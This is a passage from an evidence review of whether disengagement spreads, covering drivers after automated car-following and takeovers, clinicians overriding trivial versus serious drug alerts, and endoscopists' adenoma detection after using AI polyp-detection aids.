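In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020) tested whether the size of the automated gap affects how people later follow a car manually. They recruited 32 people for a simulated urban drive at up to 40 mph and analysed data from 28. Everyone first followed a car manually, then completed four rounds of about five minutes of automation followed by about five minutes of manual driving. The automation kept a gap of 0.5 seconds in two rounds and 1.5 seconds in the other two, and the team varied which came first.

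Drivers left an average gap of 3.78 seconds before using the automation and about 2.7 seconds afterwards. Part of that reduction may come from drivers growing used to the simulator, since they always drove manually first and left unusually long gaps on that drive. Louw and colleagues give 1.2 to 2.5 seconds as the normal range on real roads. Nobody drove manually throughout, so the study cannot show how much the gap would have shrunk without automation.

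Drivers shortened their own gap by 1.25 seconds after the automation had followed closely and by 0.9 seconds after it had kept further back. Familiarity with the simulator cannot easily explain this difference of 0.35 seconds (about 6 metres at 40 mph), because the same people experienced both automated gaps in varied order. The difference is therefore the best estimate of how much they copied the automation, though it is smaller than the headline reduction.

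Drivers also shortened the gap more when they took over with a car already in front of them (1.23 seconds) than when they caught up with a new one later (0.92 seconds). This suggests that some kept the gap the automation had set. They did not seem to realise it. Most considered the 0.5-second gap unsafe, and 92% denied keeping the same distance afterwards. Their gaps were much longer than 0.5 seconds, but shorter than before.

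Studies of ordinary adaptive cruise control have had mixed results. Louw and colleagues cite one in which drivers followed more closely after using it, another in which experienced users left longer gaps, and a third that found no change. Differences in the gap each system keeps might explain some of the disagreement.

### A short gap is not the same as inattention

Following too closely is dangerous because it leaves less time to brake but, like a late swerve, it is not in itself inattention. These drivers may still have been paying attention. Louw and colleagues cite research in which drivers who preferred to give more attention to other activities tended to leave longer gaps, presumably to give themselves more time.

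Skottke and colleagues propose two explanations for the shorter gaps. After a long spell 8 metres behind another car, a gap of 50 metres may look larger than it did before. Drivers may also have learned that following closely had done them no harm, and so accepted more risk. Both effects could occur in a driver who is watching the car in front intently.

Lane keeping is a somewhat better indicator of attention, since distracted drivers tend to wander. The convoy experiment found no increase in wandering attributable to automation. Louw and colleagues measured how steadily drivers held their following distance, another sign of vehicle control, and also found no change.

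Results for systems that steer are less reassuring. Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, tested people in a simulator before, during and after they used a lane-keeping system. They wandered more within the lane after using it than before. This could mean they were less attentive, but they may also have lost some practice at steering or come to expect the system to correct them.

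The Louw experiment also comes close to testing a permission separately from the automation. Two groups used the same automation. One was free to look around while the car drove, as if supervising it. The other played a touchscreen game, searching for upward-pointing arrows, which took their eyes off the road. When they drove manually afterwards, both groups shortened their gaps to the car ahead by almost exactly the same amount. Permission to look away therefore made no measurable difference to how closely people followed, although the team did not measure where they looked while driving manually.

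The remedy depends on the cause. A manufacturer can discourage close following by programming the automation to keep a longer gap, as Louw and colleagues recommend, but that would not stop a driver from continuing to look at a phone.

### The first seconds after a takeover

Most newer research concerns systems with a broader permission. At SAE Level 3, drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car can also stop safely by itself if they don't. Some of these experiments measured where drivers looked after taking over, which is a much closer measure of attention than following distance.

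*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) tested 30 Volvo employees on public roads around Gothenburg. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a person in the back seat drove it with a second set of controls. Each participant had four automated drives of four to six minutes, during which they could read or use their phones. Each drive ended with a request to take over within six seconds.

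| Period | Median share of time looking at the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Last 30 seconds of automation | 41% |
| 0–6 seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15–30 seconds after the request | 71% |
| Ordinary manual driving | 71–75% |

Drivers' attention to the road returned to normal about 15 seconds after the request to take over. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 330 metres in that time. Not all of this delay is carryover from automation. For up to six of the 15 seconds, the driver had not yet taken over. The request also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because it appeared on the instrument panel with a shrinking bar that showed the time left. One second after it appeared, only 8% of glances were on the road, so a different display might shorten the delay.

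The finding may understate carryover. Participants were alone when they recorded their ordinary manual driving, but a member of the research team sat with them during the automated trips, which may have encouraged them to watch the road. The coders also stopped coding 30 seconds after each takeover request, so they would have missed a driver who looked up for the takeover and returned to a phone a minute later.

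Gaze data from a simulator suggest the same about transitions between automated and manual driving. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked at a tablet most often during handovers and takeovers, less often during automated driving, and least often during manual driving.

Gaze data can also miss when a driver's mind stays partly on an earlier task after the switch to manual driving. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers?* calls this attention residue. It resembles the distraction that lingered after voice tasks in the Utah phone experiments.

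### Reactions to a hazard after automation

The late responses and sharp swerves found in simulators may partly reflect how researchers timed the hazard. In many of these studies, the hazard appears at the same moment as the request to take over. The driver then has to find the wheel and pedals before reacting, while a driver in manual mode is already using them, so the first driver would respond later even if both noticed the hazard equally quickly.

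In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn and colleagues separated the takeover request from the hazard on a Swedish test track. Seventeen drivers played a game while a simulated traffic-jam system drove, once for 4.5 minutes and once for 14 minutes. The request to take over came five to seven seconds before the car in front moved aside to reveal traffic cones, which the drivers had to steer between at around 65 km/h.

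No one crashed, and drivers did not react later after automation than in manual driving. They began to steer 3.4 seconds before reaching the first cone after the short automated drive, 3.2 seconds after the long one, and 3.0 seconds in manual driving. After automation, their highest speed was about 1 metre per second greater and they cornered slightly harder. The higher speed may not reflect inattention, because Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the cars slowed a little while drivers looked for the accelerator, and that drivers then sped up to catch the car in front.

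Practice may have hidden a small delay, because every driver went through the cones manually before trying them after automation. The cones were also a mild hazard that everyone expected. Still, the result suggests that much of the delay in earlier experiments came from their timing, and that a few seconds' notice removes it. Drivers using partial automation do not always get such notice, since a Level 2 system may neither react to a hazard nor ask them to act.

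The European project L3Pilot, which sponsored this study and Louw's, also looked at longer use. In *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues report that people who used automated driving repeatedly came to trust it and rate it more highly. They conclude that more research is needed on whether using it changes manual driving immediately afterwards. None of the experiments on gaze or hazards followed people through weeks of everyday use, long enough for a habit to form.

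### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would lend the same model of car to three randomly assigned groups. The first would drive without automation. The second would use partial automation that required hands on the wheel, checked by a touch sensor that drivers could not fool by nudging the wheel with a knee. The third would use the same automation but be allowed to let go of the wheel. All the cars would have the same cameras.

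For the first month, everyone would drive manually to get used to the car and forget about the cameras. The second and third groups would then use the automation for at least three months, except on randomly chosen days when the researchers disabled it. In the last month, nobody would have the automation. Coders who did not know each driver's group would record side tasks and glances away from the road during manual driving.

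Let Δ be the change in the share of manual driving time that a group spends distracted, from the first month to the last. Two subtractions would then separate the effects that earlier studies have mixed together:

$$\text{effect of the automation} = \Delta_{\text{hands on}} - \Delta_{\text{none}}$$

$$\text{effect of the permission} = \Delta_{\text{hands free}} - \Delta_{\text{hands on}}$$

The researchers could use the no-automation days to measure how soon any effect appeared, and the last month to measure how long it lasted. If drivers were distracted only in the first minute after switching off the automation, the problem would be the takeover. If they still reached for their phones in slow traffic weeks later, habit would be a better explanation. The researchers could also randomly assign the automation's following gap within the second and third groups. If drivers merely copied the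 automation, the assigned gap would affect how closely they followed other cars but not how often they looked away.

Such a study would need many more drivers than the Volvo trial. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups, the number of drivers in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^{2}}{\delta^{2}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the change from one driver to another. If σ were 8 points, which is only a guess, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 110 drivers per group. With ten per group, as in the Volvo trial, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points, twice the largest increase in manual distraction that the trial found.

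## Clinical alerts: does ignoring trivial warnings lead to ignoring serious ones?

A doctor who prescribes on a computer may get trivial and serious warnings in the same kind of window, minutes apart. If being allowed to ignore trivial warnings ever leads people to ignore serious ones, it should happen here. AHRQ PSNet treats this effect as established, but few studies have tested it directly.

### How an alert reaches a prescriber

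When a doctor or nurse practitioner selects a drug, the software checks it against the patient's record. If it finds a conflict, such as an allergy or an interaction with another drug, it opens a window that interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an interaction alert describes the problem and its possible consequences, and often recommends closer monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. The prescriber can follow the advice or override the alert and continue.

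At one Baltimore hospital, an alert window appeared when prescribers tried to sign their orders. If a drug triggered several warnings, the window showed them together in the same font, whatever their importance. Over five months, about a quarter of 241,915 orders triggered at least one alert, and prescribers accepted 5.3% of the alerts.

Many alerts name a real drug risk that doesn't apply to the patient. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, point out that intensive care units (ICUs) can accept some risky combinations because staff monitor patients continuously. Other alerts warn that a drug is unsafe for people with poor kidney function when the patient's test result has only dipped for a few days. Software can also check too wide a period, which *Overall performance of a drug–drug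 interaction clinical decision support system* gives as one cause of false alarms at a large teaching hospital. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of the "very severe" alerts there.

### Why a high override rate proves little

Suppose a doctor gets 90 trivial alerts and 10 serious ones, dismisses all the trivial ones and acts on all the serious ones. The override rate is 90%, even though the doctor has made no mistakes. To find mistakes, reviewers have to read patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

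At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. Reviewers judged about 40% of the overrides inappropriate. Two outpatient studies show that the override rate is a poor guide to the share of overrides that are inappropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in US primary care, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

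| Alerts | Overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients, several types | 73% | About 60% |
| Primary care, drug interactions | 60% | 68% |
| Outpatients, kidney-related | 78% | 29% |

The hospital and kidney studies had similar override rates, but kidney-related overrides were only about half as likely to be appropriate. The samples also differ, since the primary care reviewers looked only at the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Their figure may not apply to all prescribers.

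Within the 793-bed hospital, the differences between types of alert were even larger. Reviewers approved 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2% of overrides of alerts suggesting a substitute drug because of the patient's kidney function. In intensive care, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

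None of these figures measures spread, because clinicians also make wrong decisions about alerts for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging a risk or not knowing about it. Spread is the part that trivial alerts cause:

$$\text{spread} = \Pr(\text{wrong override of a serious alert} \mid \text{trivial alerts shown}) - \Pr(\text{wrong override of a serious alert} \mid \text{trivial alerts hidden})$$

To estimate how much ignoring trivial alerts leads clinicians to ignore serious ones, researchers need a record of which alerts were serious, a judgment of each response, and a comparison in which clinicians saw fewer trivial alerts.

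### A term that few researchers define

Researchers usually call this problem alert fatigue, but they rarely say how to tell whether a clinician has it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. But alerts are the supposed cause of fatigue, so counting them can't show whether they do any harm.

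The other reviews reported various measures without calling them fatigue. Twelve of the 22 gave the number of alerts and ten gave override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, so their results are hard to combine. A hospital could report the same drop in overrides whether it removed useless alerts or persuaded doctors to heed useful ones.

Ray and colleagues suggest using override rates to recognise alert fatigue. If clinicians have stopped reading alerts, they should override every type about equally often, and the most relevant type should have the most wrong overrides. In an earlier outpatient study, interaction alerts had the most wrong overrides but not the highest override rate, so clinicians there seem to have underestimated interaction alerts rather than ignored all alerts. Override rates also differed by type at the 793-bed hospital, so its clinicians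 were still distinguishing between alerts to some extent.

For future studies, the review proposes defining alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. This comes close to measuring whether inattention spreads from trivial alerts to serious ones. Dismissing a trivial alert counts as an appropriate response, so doctors who only dismissed trivial alerts faster would not appear fatigued. But researchers would still need a comparison group to show that the trivial alerts caused the fall, and nobody has yet validated the measure.

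### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations against each other. One was overload, where clinicians with too much information and too little time can't pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

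The team analysed the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts about interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

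To test for overload, the team compared clinicians' acceptance rates with how much work they had, how complex it was, and how many of their alerts repeated the same alert for the same patient within a year. The team used these repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that clinicians with more of that factor accepted fewer alerts, after adjusting for the other factors.

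| Factor | Acceptance of reminders (95% interval) | Acceptance of drug alerts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 1.49 (1.03–2.17) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) | 1.39 (0.44–4.39) |
| Repeats 5 percentage points higher | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |
| Patients with more conditions (one more on average) | 0.49 (0.23–1.03) | 0.37 (0.05–2.74) |
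| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders with a 10% lower chance. The number of visits made no difference. Most of the drug-alert results are inconclusive because acceptance was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall.

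The 30% drop in acceptance may partly reflect a shortage of time rather than a loss of attention. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the predicted acceptance rate is 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the clinician still accepts almost as many as before.

Overriding reminders could also increase the number of reminders and repeats a clinician sees, because an ignored reminder may come back at the patient's next visit. The study compared clinicians without changing what any of them saw, so it can't determine whether this happened.

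The results most relevant to spread are those that compare reminders with drug alerts, and they give no sign that inattention passed from one to the other. Clinicians who received more reminders accepted more drug alerts, whereas they should have accepted fewer if the reminders had made them careless about drug alerts. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this second result. It could also explain the first.

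The test of desensitization was much smaller. Only six new reminders ran for at least six months and reached enough clinicians to be included, with 46 clinicians in all. If repetition dulled the response, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose for about six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

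These clinicians were already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year. If their habituation had spread to new reminders, they might have ignored a new one from its first day because it looked like the others, and acceptance would then have stayed flat, as it mostly did. The test is therefore evidence against clinicians growing indifferent to a particular alert over time, but it isn't evidence against indifference they had already developed from earlier alerts. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitization does seem to happen in some settings.

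The study had no data on how severe the drug alerts were or whether overrides were appropriate. A small chart review that it cites comes closer to measuring spread. Expert reviewers looked for inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor linked to these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Spread would produce this pattern, but patients who trigger many alerts at once may also be harder to treat.

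### Overriding as a habit

Both explanations assume that clinicians at least start to process an alert. Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017) argue in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* that overloaded clinicians often don't. Cues on the screen trigger the override, and the clinician repeats it with little conscious intention. If so, an override rate is weak evidence of whether clinicians find alerts useful, because many overrides involve no judgment.

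Observation supports part of this. For Santucci, Day and Baysari's *Evaluation of hospital-wide computerised decision support in an intensive care unit*, an observer followed 20 doctors in a Sydney ICU for about 62 hours. The doctors triggered 166 alerts, read fewer than half, and changed an order after four alerts.

The largest test, *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), analysed 66,049 appearances of one alert at a hospital in Singapore. The alert reminded physicians to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter because of the risk of infection. The hospital introduced it in March 2017, so the researchers could follow all 1,152 physicians from their first alert. Physicians dismissed the alert 91% of the time, and 73% of all alerts disappeared within three seconds. Physicians took an average of 5.9 seconds to deal with their first alert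 and 2.4 seconds with their 60th.

The team calculated each physician's "habit strength" with a formula from learning theory:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha\,(a_t - H_t)$$

Here *H* starts at 0, *a* is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row bring *H* to 0.40, and 60 bring it to 0.95. An increase of one standard deviation in *H* went with 64–81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. This held for physicians of every rank, from interns to senior specialists.

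However, *H* is essentially an average of past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones, and either habit or a settled decision would make past dismissals predict future ones. The alert came back every time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. A physician who had already decided that the patient needed the catheter could dismiss the alert in a second without rereading it. Wang and colleagues accounted for how often each physician had seen the alert for each patient, which helps, but they acknowledge that they can't isolate habit as the cause.

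Even if this is a habit, the study followed responses to a single alert, so it shows more clearly that the habit deepened than that it spread. These physicians presumably had plenty of practice at dismissing other alerts, yet they spent almost six seconds on this one when it was new. It looked different from the hospital's other alerts. Perhaps the habit of dismissing those did not carry over at first because the familiar cues were missing. Testing that would require showing some physicians the same message in the usual format.

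### Taking trivial alerts away

If trivial alerts cause clinicians to wrongly override serious ones, removing the trivial alerts should improve responses to the serious alerts that remain. Many evaluations instead measure the overall override rate, which falls even if nobody's behavior changes. In a paediatric hospital that Ancker and colleagues mention, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without paying any more attention.

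In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking the most severe alerts separately. They studied 3,277 outpatient clinicians whose organisation had moved to a commercial record system with six times as many interaction alerts. The organisation later turned off the least severe alerts, which halved the total. Acceptance of the most severe alerts then rose from 9.1% to 12.7%.

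That means clinicians accepted 3.6 more of every 100 severe alerts. If removing the trivial alerts caused the gain, those alerts had been drawing some attention away from serious ones. Clinicians still overrode 87% of severe alerts afterwards, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of those overrides were wrong. There was also no comparison group, so other changes over the same period could account for some or all of the gain.

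The strongest trial took place in nine Dutch ICUs in 2018 and 2019. Bakker (2023) reports in *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* that a panel of specialists judged that 40% of the drug interactions it assessed were irrelevant in intensive care. The ICUs then switched, one each month in random order, to a system that gave alerts only for the interactions the panel considered relevant. The units still waiting to switch served as the comparison group (a stepped-wedge design).

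Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 26.2 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 doses after the switch, compared with 35.6 before it. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% interval 5–18%). Bakker adds that patient monitoring improved. The trial counted high-risk combinations that patients received, so a change in the mix of alerts could not produce the result by itself.

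But the trial did more than remove alerts. According to the protocol by Bakker and colleagues, it removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts in only five of the nine ICUs, the ones that already had such alerts. The other four got them for the first time, which could have reduced dangerous drug combinations without any change in alert fatigue. Every unit also received training and two reports comparing its record with the others'. Results from the five units with existing alerts would be better evidence of whether ignoring trivial alerts leads to ignoring serious ones, though the training and reports could have contributed to any improvement there too.

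A cleaner experiment would hide low-value alerts at randomly chosen hospitals while keeping the serious alerts, training and feedback the same everywhere. Reviewers who did not know which hospitals were chosen would then judge the responses to serious alerts.

### Making serious alerts different

Hospitals can also keep the trivial alerts and make the serious ones stand out. AHRQ PSNet recommends sorting alerts into tiers by severity and letting only the most severe interrupt a prescriber's work. Paterno and colleagues used 2004 data to compare two hospitals that had the same service for checking drug interactions, only one of which sorted its alerts into tiers. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

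A 100% acceptance rate most likely reflects a hard stop, a window that does not let the prescriber continue with the order, because busy people rarely agree with a computer every time. Wright and colleagues found the same rate in the older record system that their clinicians had used, and it fell to 8.4% after the change to a commercial system. They argue that the larger number of alerts can't fully explain the fall, and they put more weight on when alerts appeared and on the lack of any clear difference between severe and minor ones. If the older system did block the order, its 100% rate is not evidence that clinicians were paying attention.

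A small randomized trial gives better evidence that design affects attention. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a commercial alert that suggested prescribing a beta-blocker, a heart drug, with a version researchers had redesigned.

| Response to the alert | Redesigned | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 106 | 59 |
| Not dismissed outright | 66 (62%) | 17 (29%) |
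| Beta-blocker prescribed | 15 (14%) | 0 |

Clinicians in both groups worked in the same health system, so a general difference in alert load probably doesn't explain the result. A better-designed alert could still get their attention, whatever habits they had formed with other alerts. However, the trial tested a suggestion to start a useful treatment, not a warning of danger. It can't show which feature of the new design mattered, or whether clinicians would keep responding after seeing the alert for a year.

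A hard stop would not depend on attention, but it would also block prescribers who are right to override. At the teaching hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The pharmacists may have missed some errors, but if they were mostly right, a hard stop on the whole category would have blocked far more good decisions than bad ones. In that case, the category would also be a poor test of spread, because most of the alerts that prescribers dismissed were not serious for the particular patient.

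## Clinicians' performance when an AI aid is switched off

A drug alert interrupts a prescriber who has already made a decision, whereas some newer aids search an image at the same time as the doctor. A doctor who knows that software is also looking may search less carefully, and might continue to do so when it is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals have switched this kind of aid on and off and counted what doctors found.

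### How computer-aided polyp detection works

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists miss 20–26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Computer-aided detection checks the live video with a neural network trained on labelled colonoscopy images. It marks possible polyps on the screen, and the endoscopist decides whether they are real.

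Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a high rate are less likely to get bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the rate was 44.7% with an AI detection aid and 36.7% without one.

No rule lets endoscopists look less carefully while the aid is on, so any permission to do so is tacit, as it is with trivial drug alerts. But it is much easier to recognise when the aid is on than when an alert is trivial, because the doctor can see whether the software is running. Inattention would have spread if using the aid made endoscopists less careful in examinations without it.

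### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this at four centres that introduced the AI aid ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The equipment then switched the aid on or off automatically according to the date. The team compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

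| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6–10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of detection were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53–0.89).

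The adenomas doctors no longer found seem to have been mostly less dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, and doctors found six cancers before the AI aid was introduced and eight afterwards. There were too few of these cases to rule out a modest change.

The fall also varied by centre. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but barely changed at the centre with the lowest (21.7% to 20.9%). Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why detection fell further at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if detection across the four centres combined had happened to be unusually high that autumn.

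### What the random allocation can show

Because the date determined whether the aid was on, doctors could not save it for difficult patients. Patients on days with and without the aid should therefore have been alike, which makes it fair to compare the 25.3% with the 22.4%. The comparison estimates how much the aid helps doctors who already work with it. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

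The finding that attracted attention compares the 28.4% from before AI was introduced with the 22.4% from afterwards. Randomly allocating the later patients doesn't make them similar to the earlier ones. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether every patient examined without AI after the introduction was randomly allocated.

The study also had no centres that carried on without AI, so it lacked the comparison group that a difference in differences needs. In a large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report that detection fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 veterans' facilities that had not received an aid. If detection at Polish centres without AI had fallen by the same 0.7 points, the estimated effect would shrink only from 6.0 to 5.3 points, whereas a fall of 6 points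 would reduce it to zero.

Detection in Poland was low even with the aid on, which suggests that something else had changed. According to *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials, ENDO-AID raises the detection rate by about 26%. That would have taken the Polish centres from 28.4% to about 36%, but they reached only 25.3%. A change in patients or working conditions would lower detection whether the aid was on or off. Carelessness caused by the aid could also lower both rates, but it would have to be enough to cancel out the aid's benefit. The aid may also help less in routine practice than in trials.

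### Patients, workload and time

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that this heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than these figures suggest.

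The change in patients is a more serious problem. The later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised detection, but its median age was 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the result. However, the centres had not recorded why the patient was examined in 35% of cases before the introduction and 40% after it, and the reason strongly affects detection. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in more than half of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in fewer than a third of those who came because of symptoms. A modest shift between such groups could therefore account for part of the fall in detection in Poland.

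Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit the influence of long-term trends. The season could still be a cause, since they compared autumn with winter. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

### The letters and the authors' reply

In December 2025 the journal printed several responses. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but objected to treating it as a reason to retreat from AI. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel lining. They considered this harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they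 need when the tool fails. Their remedies included scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

In another letter, printed beside van de Sande and colleagues' response, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer but are harder to recognise and were not included in the Polish detection rate. The Polish team replied that the effect might well be larger for such lesions. They called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Omer Ahmad's companion commentary in the journal was less cautious. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes it as calling the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

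The paper also raised a problem for earlier trials of detection aids. If using an aid makes doctors worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will exaggerate the aid's benefit. The veterans' study can be used to check for a benefit without this problem, because doctors at its control facilities had not been given the aid. Detection rose by 4.2 points at the 42 facilities that received the aid and fell by 0.7 points at the control facilities. The difference in differences is therefore 4.9 points, a gain that could not have come from exposed doctors getting worse at working unaided.

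The veterans' study could not test directly for deskilling. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers did not know which colonoscopies doctors had performed with the aid, so they couldn't identify the unaided ones. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will remove the comparison group.

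### Three years in Yokohama

A hospital in Yokohama, Japan, installed a detection aid in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched patients on characteristics that affect detection, such as age and the reason for the examination, which left 2,356 in each group. The journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

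In a conference abstract on the same study, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, report detection rates of 40.5% with the aid and 32.4% without. To see whether unaided performance changed over time, the team kept a running score called a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, the score after *n* colonoscopies is

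$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p - x_i)$$

where *p* is the expected detection rate and *x* is 1 if the examination found an adenoma and 0 if it did not. With an expected rate of 25%, a doctor who finds adenomas in 16 of 50 patients scores 12.5 − 16 = −3.5. A falling line therefore means better performance than expected.

Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital introduced AI improved over time in unaided examinations. The others showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection did not decline.

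This is reassuring, but the study has some of the same weaknesses as the Polish one. It had no group of doctors who never used AI, and over three years doctors may improve with practice, which could hide a harmful effect. A running score also measures doctors against a fixed standard, so if the standard were 25%, someone who slipped from 40% to 32% would still appear to be doing well. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that it came from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the aid. The editorial also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

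### The dispute over large lesions

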